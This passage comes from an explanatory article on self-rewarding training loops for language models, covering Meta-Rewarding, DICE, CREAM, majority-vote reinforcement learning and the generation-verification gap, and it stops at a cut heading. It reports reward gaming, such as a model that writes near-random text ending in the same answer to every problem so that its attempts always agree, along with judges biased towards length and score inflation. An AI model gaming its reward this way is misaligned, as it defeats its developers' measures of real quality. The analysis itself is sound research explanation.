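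Later papers therefore report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. They also change how the loop picks its pairs. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta, the winner is the shortest of the answers scoring near the top, and the loser is the longest of those scoring near the bottom. A parameter $\rho$ sets how near a score must be. If scores run from 2 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.1, the shortest answer scoring above 4.7 wins.

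Answers in that study stayed at about 2,000 characters for four rounds, but the pressure towards longer answers remained. In the fourth round, the researchers had to raise $\rho$ to 0.4 to hold the length steady. Raising $\rho$ overrides the judge's scores more often. When scores range from 2 to 5, a value of 0.4 lets a short answer that scored 3.8 beat a longer one that scored 5.

### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge as well

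Yuan and colleagues trained the model to write better answers and hoped that its judging would improve too. Meta-Rewarding trains the judging directly. The model scores each answer 11 times, with written reasoning, and the researchers pick the answer whose scores vary most. The same model, acting as a "meta-judge", compares these judgements two at a time and picks the one that applies the rubric better. The researchers present each pair in both orders because the model tends to favour a judgement based on its position. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair, and the researchers use DPO to train the model on these pairs and the ordinary pairs of answers.

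The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and gave it Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. Its length-controlled win rate then rose from 25.5 per cent to 27.9, 32.7, 35.5 and 39.4 over four rounds. A similar loop without the meta-judge reached 26.9, 30.4, 34.9 and 35.5, so it had nearly stopped improving by the fourth round, while the other was still improving. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, the final scores were closer, at 29.1 per cent with the meta-judge and 27.3 without it, with margins of error of about two points.

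It is less clear that better judging produced the gain. The researchers tested the judges on 170 pairs of answers on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. After four rounds, the Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4 per cent of them, compared with 56.0 per cent for the original Llama model. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. In a second test, each judge chose the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 checked the choice. Meta-Rewarding led by several points in the first three rounds, but the two loops were almost equal after the fourth, at 64.5 and 64.4 per cent.

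The meta-judge also became biased towards higher scores. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63 per cent of the time at first and 98 per cent after one round of training, so it was choosing almost regardless of the reasoning in the judgements. The judge began to give higher scores too. Its average for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left it less room to tell good answers apart. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. A meta-judge adds another layer of checking, but the same model does the checking, with no outside standard for the scores.

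### DICE: the score that preference training leaves behind

A model trained with DPO can rank answers without a rubric. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used the score

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model it started from. An answer scores highly if training made it more likely. The method, DICE, starts with a model that has been through one round of DPO on outside preference data. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers are used for another round of DPO. In the next round, answers are scored by comparing the new model with the previous one. Each round therefore pushes the model further in the direction of the last, starting with the direction set by the outside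 data.

This score was a fairly good measure of the quality of the model's own answers. On 500 pairs, it matched GPT-4o's choice 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6 per cent for one trained on 555,000 comparisons.

It heavily favoured longer answers, though. The winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty $\alpha|y|$ proportional to the answer's length and searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average length difference close to zero. This fix accounts for most of the improvement in one of their comparisons. Zephyr-7B started with a length-controlled win rate of 12.7 per cent. A round of training on self-generated pairs raised it to 13.3 per cent without the penalty, 18.9 with it, and 14.4 with twice the penalty. Answers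 under the doubled penalty averaged only 876 characters.

DICE also mixes the original preference data into each round so that the model does not forget what it learned from that data. The best runs used equal parts of original data and new pairs. Over two rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7 to 20.7 per cent for Zephyr and from 18.2 to 27.6 per cent for a Llama-3 model. When the same models judged with a written rubric instead, Zephyr ended at 14.1 per cent and the Llama-3 model at 21.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

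### CREAM: doubting labels that change from round to round

In these loops, the judge labels one answer in every preference pair as better, even when the two are equally good. The model then learns a difference that doesn't exist and applies it when judging the next round. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tried to detect such labels by checking whether the previous round's model would have ranked the answers the same way.

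The model writes five answers to a prompt, which makes ten possible pairs. Both the current model and its predecessor rank the five, using an implicit reward like DICE's. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of pairs that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then minimises

$$C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y^+,y^-)+(1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y^-,y^+)$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers ranked best and worst. The second term is the same loss with the winner and loser swapped. If $C$ is 0.9, the combined loss is lowest when the model's implied probability that $y^+$ is the better answer equals 90 per cent, so training stops pushing there. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing towards certainty.

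Wang and colleagues ran the loop on a Llama-3 model with about 8 billion parameters and measured average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and arithmetic. Their plain loop also used the implicit reward, because models of this size judge answers poorly with a rubric.

| Preference rounds | Plain loop (%) | CREAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
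| 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
| 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

The plain loop gained less than one point and then lost more than twelve. CREAM peaked at the third round and then fell by about one point. These tests have known answers, so the decline does not depend on a judge's preferences.

It is harder to say how much of CREAM's success comes from spotting doubtful labels. CREAM applies one average $C$ to every pair in a round, so it softens clear preferences as much as doubtful ones. In the first round, $C$ was 0.39, and when $C$ is below 0.5, the loss favours the answer that the model ranked worst. This low figure partly results from the method, because the predecessor in that round ranks answers by their plain probability, while the current model's reward subtracts the same probability. Accuracy still rose in that round, which suggests that some of the benefit came from restraining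 the model rather than from following its rankings. Calculating $C$ in each round did help, however, since accuracy after two rounds was lower, at 81.29 per cent, when the researchers set the rate by hand.

Checking for consistency also cannot reveal an error that both models share. On the older and weaker Llama-2, the plain loop's score fell from 49.35 to 40.08 per cent in two rounds, while CREAM reached 50.51. An external reward model, which also had access to the correct answers for the training questions, raised the same model's score to 59.35. Llama-2 mainly lacked reliable information about which answers were right, and comparison with a recent version of itself provided little of it.

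### Temporal Self-Rewarding: when winners and losers look alike

A loop can also stall because the model's worst answer to a prompt improves along with its best, which leaves less difference between them for the model to learn from. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the winning and losing answers in each round of a plain loop. The gap between the two scores shrank ninefold over four rounds.

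The gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction and size of each training step, shows why this matters:

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the current difference in implicit reward between the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The bracket is the change that would make the winner more likely minus the change that would make the loser more likely. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, these changes nearly cancel. The paper proves that the bracket shrinks towards zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge.

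A vanishing gradient only stops a model from changing, though Wang and colleagues call this a collapse of training. It would explain why a loop levels off, but not why one gets much worse, as CREAM's plain loop did. Stopping may even be the right outcome if the two answers are equally good.

Their fix takes the two answers in each pair from earlier and later versions of the model. The loser comes from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. To find a better winner, the researchers train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and have it answer the same prompts. If the current model scores one of the new answers above its own best, that answer becomes the winner. The researchers then train the current model again on the improved pairs. Each round trains two models, so they compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of the plain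 loop.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate reached 29.4 per cent, against 19.7 for the plain loop. Using old answers as losers accounted for most of the gain, since that step alone reached 29.1 per cent when run for four rounds. At 70 billion parameters, the win rate was only slightly higher than the plain loop's, at 33.7 per cent against 32.9, although the length-controlled gap was larger, at 38.7 against 35.6. A stronger model may benefit less from the method, or the fixed budget of two rounds may suit small models better. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

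Comparing answers from different models also allows self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own writing too highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models, including two trained to reason at length before answering, gave their own answers higher win rates than reference judgements did. In a plain loop, every candidate comes from the same model, so a general bias toward its own style largely cancels out. In the temporal version, the current model judges its own answers against those of an earlier version of itself, so this bias could affect the verdict.

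In one experiment, an outside judge with 13 billion parameters did the scoring. Both loops improved and the temporal version kept its lead, so self-preference can't be the whole reason for the lead. But an outside judge can have a similar problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model can favour the style of the base model it was built from, and so give inflated rewards to any related model it is used to train. The paper argues that no simple global correction can remove this bias, because style is entangled with content and the bias changes with the prompt.

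### A theory with probability as the reward

These experiments leave open why a model should gain anything from its own verdicts. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical account of a simplified loop. It has no rubric. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model $\pi_t$ gives it:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$$

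Each round looks for the model with the highest expected reward, minus a charge for moving away from the current one:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_t(y\mid x)\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

In this formula a larger $\beta$ makes movement cheaper, the reverse of its role in DPO. For any reward, the solution is $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{\beta r_t}$, where $\propto$ means "after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". Putting in the log-probability gives

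$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}$$

Fu and colleagues carry out the update with a squared-error loss, which implies an exponent of $1+1/\beta$ instead. The two exponents agree when $\beta=1$, and each round then squares the probabilities and rescales them.

Suppose a model is asked whether antibiotics cure a cold, and gives one answer with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Squaring these gives 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the more likely answer to $0.36/0.52=0.69$. A second round raises it to 0.84 and a third to 0.96. The formula uses no information about medicine or what the user wants, so after three rounds the model is right 96 per cent of the time if it initially favoured "no", and wrong 96 per cent of the time if it favoured "yes".

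Sharpening a model means making its most likely answers even more likely. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any process that favours answers the model itself scores highly, and treats log-probability as the simplest such score.

### What the theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues measure how unsure a model is with the policy condition number:

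$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's most likely answer to prompt $x$, and the average is over prompts. A model that is always certain has a condition number of 1. For the question about colds, the condition number falls from 1.67 to 1.04 over three rounds. Long answers make it much larger. If a model gives each word of its most likely 100-word answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so the condition number is about 38,000.

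Their first result is a lower bound on failure after one round, where failure means that the new model gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less. With $n$ training samples and a set $\Pi$ of models that training could produce, there are hard cases in which every method of this kind has

$$\Pr\left[\pi_1(y_1^*(x)\mid x)\le\tfrac12\right]\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

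The sign $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A very unsure starting model has a large $\kappa_0$, and a single round cannot reliably make it confident unless $n$ is also large.

The result for many rounds needs three assumptions:

- Realizability: the ideal updated model is among those that training can produce.
- Minimum confidence: the probability of the model's favourite answer never falls below some $c>0$, for any prompt in any round.
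- Margin: the favourite always leads the runner-up by at least some $\gamma>0$ in log-probability. At 0.6 against 0.4, the lead is 0.41.

The last two have to hold throughout the run, so they already rule out some of the ways in which a loop could go wrong. If all three hold and $\beta$ is small enough, then after $T$ rounds, with high probability,

$$\Pr\left[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le1-\delta\right]\lesssim\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=\frac{1}{\sqrt c},\quad B_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

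The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model assigns its top answer a probability below $1-\delta$. On the right side, $A$ does not depend on the number of rounds. The condition number of the starting model appears only in $B_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If $n$ is 10,000 and $c$ is 0.01, $B_T$ is 11 times smaller after three rounds than after one. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model.

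The definitions weaken that conclusion. The minimum confidence $c$ covers every round, including the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The fading term $B_T$ is therefore never larger than the permanent term $A$, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound, a change no larger than the constants that $\lesssim$ leaves out. If the starting model is so unsure that a single round fails, $c$ is also very small, and the permanent term keeps the bound high however many rounds follow.

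Fu and colleagues also say that experiments, including those of Yuan and colleagues, show the early gains and later plateau that exponential fading predicts. But the win rate of Yuan and colleagues' model rose by 5.4 points in the first self-rewarding round and 5.1 in the second, which isn't a plateau. The theorem also doesn't cover the way their model judged answers, because it used a rubric and could give a low score to an answer it was likely to write.

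Even where it applies, the guarantee covers only the model's confidence and internal consistency. Every quantity in it describes how strongly the model prefers its own favourite answer, so a model that had become certain of a harmful answer to every prompt would satisfy the theorem. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", and no later step in the proof introduces one.

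### What would connect confidence to good answers

The missing condition is that the answers a model is most confident in are also its best. Huang and colleagues call this the sharpening mechanism and treat it as an assumption to check for each task. Suppose a model answers a hundred yes-or-no questions, giving its more likely answer a probability of 60 per cent on each, and that answer is right on 70 of them. Its average accuracy starts at 54 per cent, and three rounds of squaring the probabilities raise it to about 68.5. Accuracy cannot exceed 70 per cent, because sharpening never changes which answer is more likely. If the more likely answer is right on only 40 questions, the same three rounds lower accuracy from 48 per cent to about 41.

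In this small example, a developer could reach the ceiling without training by always taking the more likely answer. This is much harder with long answers, because there are too many possible answers to compare, and choosing the most likely word at each step can miss the most likely answer overall. Training can make that answer easier to find.

Huang and colleagues found that the condition often holds for problems with definite solutions. When Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered competition mathematics questions, its correct answers tended to be more probable than its incorrect ones. They also sampled 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often beat choosing the most likely word at each step.

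There is less reason to expect the same for human values. A model learns its probabilities largely from how people write, and what people often write can be false or unkind. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, for instance, sharpening could make a model give the wrong answer more probability. To test for this, a developer would need to check whether the model gives higher probability to the answers that people have labelled more honest or less harmful, and repeat the check as the loop led the model to produce new kinds of answers.

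A model that grades its answers against a rubric can favor an answer it was less likely to give. For example, the model that gives the wrong answer about antibiotics a probability of 0.6 might score that answer one point below the correct one when asked to grade both. With $\beta=1$, the update multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.36 in one round. Sharpening would have reinforced the mistake. The loop corrects it only because the model grades better than it answers, an advantage that researchers measure as the generation-verification gap.

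## Why gains flatten: the gap between producing and judging answers

The generation-verification gap is the gain in average answer quality from keeping, or giving more weight to, the answers that a judge prefers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defined this gap and measured how quickly it runs out over repeated rounds. The tool-call study by Cartagena and Teixeira has almost the same title but is unrelated. The experiments in Song and Zhang's paper mainly used mathematics questions with known answers. In the main runs, the models never trained on the known answers, but the researchers could use them to check every verdict the judge gave.

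### What the gap measures

A model $f$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $f(y\mid x)$. A judge $g$, which may be the same model, assigns each answer a weight $w_g(x,y)$. The weights turn $f$ into a new distribution:

$$f_g(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)\,w_g(x,y)$$

In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers the judge accepts and 0 for the rest. Let $J$ be average quality, which for mathematics is the share of correct answers. Then

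$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

If half of a model's answers are right, and two thirds of the ones it accepts are right, the gap is 17 points.

A model that is already right 99 per cent of the time can gain only one more point, however well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{q_g(x)-q(x)}{1-q(x)}\right]$$

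Here $q(x)$ is the share of right answers to prompt $x$ before filtering, and $q_g(x)$ is the share afterwards.

Training on filtered answers improves a model only under three conditions. The model's answers must vary in quality, since a judge can't choose between identical answers. The judge must be informative, so that the answers it accepts really are better on average. And training must be faithful, meaning that the new model matches the quality of the filtered answers to within a small error $\varepsilon$. Together these give

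$$J(f_{t+1})-J(f_t)\ge\text{gap}(f_t,g)-\varepsilon$$

The table shows the effect of filtering once, without further training, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The models are from Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 family and were only pretrained. Each model answered every question 128 times, then reasoned in writing about each answer and judged it correct or incorrect.

| Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
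|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 3.6 | 21.8 |

The smallest model got one answer in nine right but could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Among the larger models, the relative gap between producing and judging answers mostly grew with size, although the 14-billion-parameter model was an exception. The absolute gap never exceeded about four points, so one round of filtering could bring only a small gain, even with a good judge.

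How a model judges answers also matters. When the researchers replaced written reasoning with the probability the model gave the word "Correct", filtering lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.6 points at one setting. Models also made different mistakes with different judging methods. Qwen-2 72B, a larger and newer model, had a gap of about 2.5 points with its best single method and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass three methods.

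### Two or three rounds

Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on the Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the GSM8K questions, judged its answers and trained on the ones it accepted, and the trained model repeated the process in the next round. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds at every size. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the same drop took about four rounds. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers by the probability of the word "Correct", its gap disappeared after one round.

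Ordinary accuracy scores partly hid this. After one round, the 7- and 14-billion models scored higher than the filtered answers they had trained on. They had learned to write the final answer in the format the test required, which raised their scores without improving their mathematics. A developer who tracks only accuracy before and after training would count this as self-improvement.

The loop also changed pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. From round to round, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, but it stopped reaching some right answers that it had occasionally found before. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar result, in which repeated training raised first-attempt accuracy but reduced variety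 and performance on unfamiliar problems.

Two further runs with the 7-billion model help to identify the cause. In one, the researchers filtered the answers using the true solutions, and pass@k no longer fell for large $k$. In the other, the 72-billion model judged the answers, and pass@k fell as before. The loss of variety therefore came from wrong answers that the judge accepted, not from repeated training on the model's own answers alone. Even the much stronger judge accepted enough wrong answers to cause it. The comparison is clean, but it covers only one model and one set of questions.

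A stronger judge did help in single-round tests where one model judged another's answers. The gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model being judged, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. A small model judging a large one did not always produce a positive gap. So if the judge stays fixed while the model improves, judging gets harder each round.

### A plateau in numbers

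A judge can raise accuracy while entrenching errors. For example, suppose a model answers every prompt correctly half the time. Its judge keeps 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and training reproduces the kept answers exactly. Out of 100 answers, the judge keeps 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 67 per cent. The odds of a right answer double each round, so accuracy reaches 80 per cent after the second round and 89 per cent after the third.

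Now suppose this preference is reversed on a fifth of the prompts, perhaps because the same error affects both the model's answers and its verdicts. On these prompts, the judge keeps 40 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so the odds of a right answer halve in each round.

| Round | Accuracy, consistent judge (%) | Accuracy, judge reversed on a fifth of prompts (%) | Prompts with a right answer in ten attempts, same reversed judge (%) |
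|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 67 | 60 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 80 | 68 | 98 |
| 3 | 89 | 73 | 94 |
| 6 | 98 | 79 | 83 |

With the partly reversed judge, accuracy can't pass 80 per cent. The model becomes reliably right on four fifths of the prompts and reliably wrong on the other fifth, where its accuracy falls from 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent by round six. Averaged over all the prompts, the gains shrink from 10 points to 8 and then 5, which could be mistaken for a model approaching the limit of its ability.

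The last column reproduces the pattern in pass@k, where first-attempt accuracy keeps rising while the chance of finding a right answer in ten attempts falls. The gap closes because, after enough rounds, the answers to any one prompt are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so the judge has little left to sort. A better judge would then help very little on the prompts with nearly all wrong answers, because the model hardly ever writes a right answer for it to keep.

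Losing variety in the model's answers is harmless on prompts where it has settled on the right one. Even with a perfect judge, gains would flatten once the model reliably solved every prompt it had ever answered correctly. An imperfect judge does harm by also removing variety on prompts the model could still have learned to solve.

### Majority voting as the judge

A model can also judge its answers by majority vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family attempts each problem 32 times, and training treats the most common final answer as correct. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The process then repeats with the updated model on the next batch of problems.

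At first this worked about as well as training with the true answers. The researchers trained the model on three sets of competition problems and tested it on others. Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak for each training set, and for two of the sets it matched the best results of training with true answers.

On DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while accuracy under training with true answers kept improving. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. All its attempts then agreed, which earns the full reward.

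He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the mathematics of a single update. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ is the penalty for moving away from the current model, the best possible update raises it to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the odds double when $\beta$ is about 1.44, as in the example above. The majority vote acts like the partly reversed judge, and it is reversed on every prompt where the most common answer is wrong. If the majority answer never changes, this is sharpening again, and accuracy cannot exceed the share of prompts on which the first vote was right.

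To see this on individual problems, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

But the formula leaves out how training on one problem affects others. When the researchers trained the model on single problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, it started to get two unrelated problems right. Because all problems share the same weights, training on one can also make answers to others worse. The formula predicts a plateau with some wrong answers fixed in place, but the DAPO run fell far below its peak because the model found one response that won the vote on every problem. In tests by He and colleagues, five rewards based on confidence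 or agreement all eventually failed. Some models wrote shorter and shorter answers, and others repeated themselves. Under the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The R-Zero loop, which peaked at round 4 of 15, also relies on a majority vote. Wang, Li and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 500 test problems at several points in that run.

| Round | Right at first attempt (%) | Right in eight attempts (%) | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
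|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

The number of distinct correct solutions had started to fall by round 4, when accuracy was at its highest. After that, all three measures fell together, so the loss of variety no longer came with a gain in accuracy.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop early, using a labelled 1 per cent of the training problems to find when performance peaked. Another was to take the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed, which made training stable and gave similar accuracy. Updating the majority answers as the model changed therefore added little and made training less stable. This counts against Yuan and colleagues' hope for self-rewarding models, that a judge does more good if it improves along with the model.

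The third approach was to train only on the easiest one-third of the problems. The researchers could choose these without labels by taking the problems on which the votes agreed most. The model went through them three times without collapsing, and did about as well as a model trained with true answers on the full set. A strong majority is more often right, so this probably removed many of the prompts on which the judge was reversed.

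### A curve for the plateau

Song and colleagues measured the gap at each round but had no formula for how it shrinks. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, propose one. They give the model two scores, both measuring uncertainty, so that lower is better. $U_s$ is the uncertainty of an answer the model writes in one attempt. $U_v$ is the uncertainty of the answer it selects after writing several and judging them. The difference, $G=U_s-U_v$, drives both scores down:

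$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha(kG-b),\qquad\frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta(kG-b)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast answering and judging improve, while $k$ and $b$ set how strongly a given gap drives the change. If answering improves faster, so that $\alpha>\beta$, the gap shrinks exponentially:

$$G(t)=\left(G_0-\frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}+\frac{b}{k}$$

Progress stops when the gap reaches $b/k$, which need not be zero, so a model can stop improving while its selected answers are still better than its ordinary ones.

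The limit also depends on whether the judge improves. Suppose $b=0$ and uncertainty starts at 10 for answering and 6 for judging. If the judge never changes, uncertainty in answering falls to 6 and stops. If uncertainty in judging falls half as fast as in answering, both stop at 2.

Sun, Liang and colleagues trained four small models for ten passes and found that exponential curves fitted the uncertainties well, with an $R^2$ above 0.9 in the runs they highlight. Accuracy also rose. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini went from 30 to 45 per cent on the MATH problems it trained on.

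A good fit is weak support for the equations, though, because an exponential with free constants will fit most curves that level off. The measure of judging ability is also partly circular. After discarding answers with low grades, the method selects the one with the lowest uncertainty per word, so the selected answers would tend to look more certain even if the grades were worthless. The equations also imply, oddly, that a worse starting model can finish better, because its larger gap makes the judge improve more. With the same judge, again improving half as fast as the model, a model that starts at 12 instead of 10 ends at 0 instead of 2. The researchers describe the equations as a summary of observed behaviour and do not derive them from how neural networks learn.

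The equations also predict that a limited amount of outside data helps equally whenever it is added. The researchers tested this by replacing some selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, either at the start, throughout or near the end. Final accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between these schedules, although the largest difference favoured early use. Averaged over the three schedules, the outside answers added between one and three points on MATH and almost nothing on GSM8K, where they made one model slightly worse.

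### Facts and puzzles

On some tasks, models are no better at judging answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, a set based on real searches. Qwen-2 72B answered 41 per cent correctly, and having it filter its own answers changed that by less than a third of a percentage point. Smaller models gained less than one point or got slightly worse. A model that doesn't know who wrote a song also lacks the knowledge to check a proposed name.

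The gap between producing and judging answers does exist on factual questions, however, when a model has half learned or half forgotten the facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answer faded quickly, while the ability to recognise it lasted much better.

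A loop can't always use that gap. If a model recognises the name of the cure but never writes it, the judge has no right answer to keep. Song and colleagues filtered only the model's own answers, while Davidson and colleagues, in their main test, supplied the right answer and asked the model whether it was correct, so their results can both be true. A model's judgement can also be outdated. After the researchers changed a fact and retrained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct, so they could not have filtered out the old answer.

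A small model may also fail to improve on tasks where a large gap seems likely, such as sudoku, where checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved only 9 per cent, and filtering raised that by 17 points. Qwen-2 7B gained nothing because it couldn't check the grids.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar threshold with logic puzzles about who is lying. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters barely improved, from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent, while that of the 4-billion version rose by almost a third. The paper suggests that a model needs to solve about 30 per cent of these puzzles at the start before its judgements help more than they hurt. The figure doesn't carry over to other tasks such as sudoku, where Qwen-2 72B had a large gap despite solving fewer than one puzzle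 in ten.

### Loops that lasted longer

The longest successful run among recent studies, in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), lasted 200 rounds. It started with 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model tried to prove them. For each statement not yet proved, a second copy wrote a related but easier one for the first to practise on. A third copy, the Guide, scored these practice problems for relevance and clarity.

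The number of problems the model could solve in eight attempts rose steadily. By the end, it had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did in four attempts. The comparison favors the smaller model, which had tried each statement about 1,600 times and trained on its successes. Still, the loop kept finding new proofs long after gains had flattened in the loops described above.

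Several things kept it going. The Lean checker never accepts a wrong proof, so errors could not build up as they do with a partly reversed judge. The practice problems were aimed at a fixed list of unproved statements. The model trained only on problems it solved at most half the time, which kept it from settling too early on a few kinds of proof. With a more common training objective, variety collapsed, and the model that wrote the practice problems had too little signal to learn from.

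The Guide also mattered. Without it, more than 80 per cent of the practice problems had long, artificial conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". These problems were hard enough to earn a reward but taught the model little that helped with the real targets. The Guide's weights stayed fixed during the loop, so its standards could not drift with the other two. The researchers had also built their own judgement into it by reading problems generated in a trial run and rewriting its instructions to penalise the flaws they saw.

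*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) needed less outside help. Its system trains a model to solve one hard programming problem without any way to check solutions to that problem. The model writes simpler related problems, each with a reference program that is run to produce the expected test outputs. Practising on these raised the share of correct solutions to the original problems by 35 percentage points. The method failed where the starting model almost never solved the problem, so the earlier condition about varied answers applies here too. Although running the code can show what a program does, the model still decides which programs are worth practising on.

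Variety alone has worked less well. *R-Diverse* (2026) penalises questions that repeat earlier ones or exercise the same skill in different words. It improved in each of five rounds, ending at an average of 52.6 per cent on mathematics tests, while R-Zero fell from 49.1 to 42.9 after its third round. But five rounds may have been too few to show where the gains end. Wang, Li and colleagues ran six methods, including R-Diverse, for 15 rounds, and all six improved, levelled off and then declined. New questions can delay the loss of variety, but a vote among the model's own answers still decides what counts as right.

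### Where alignment might have a gap

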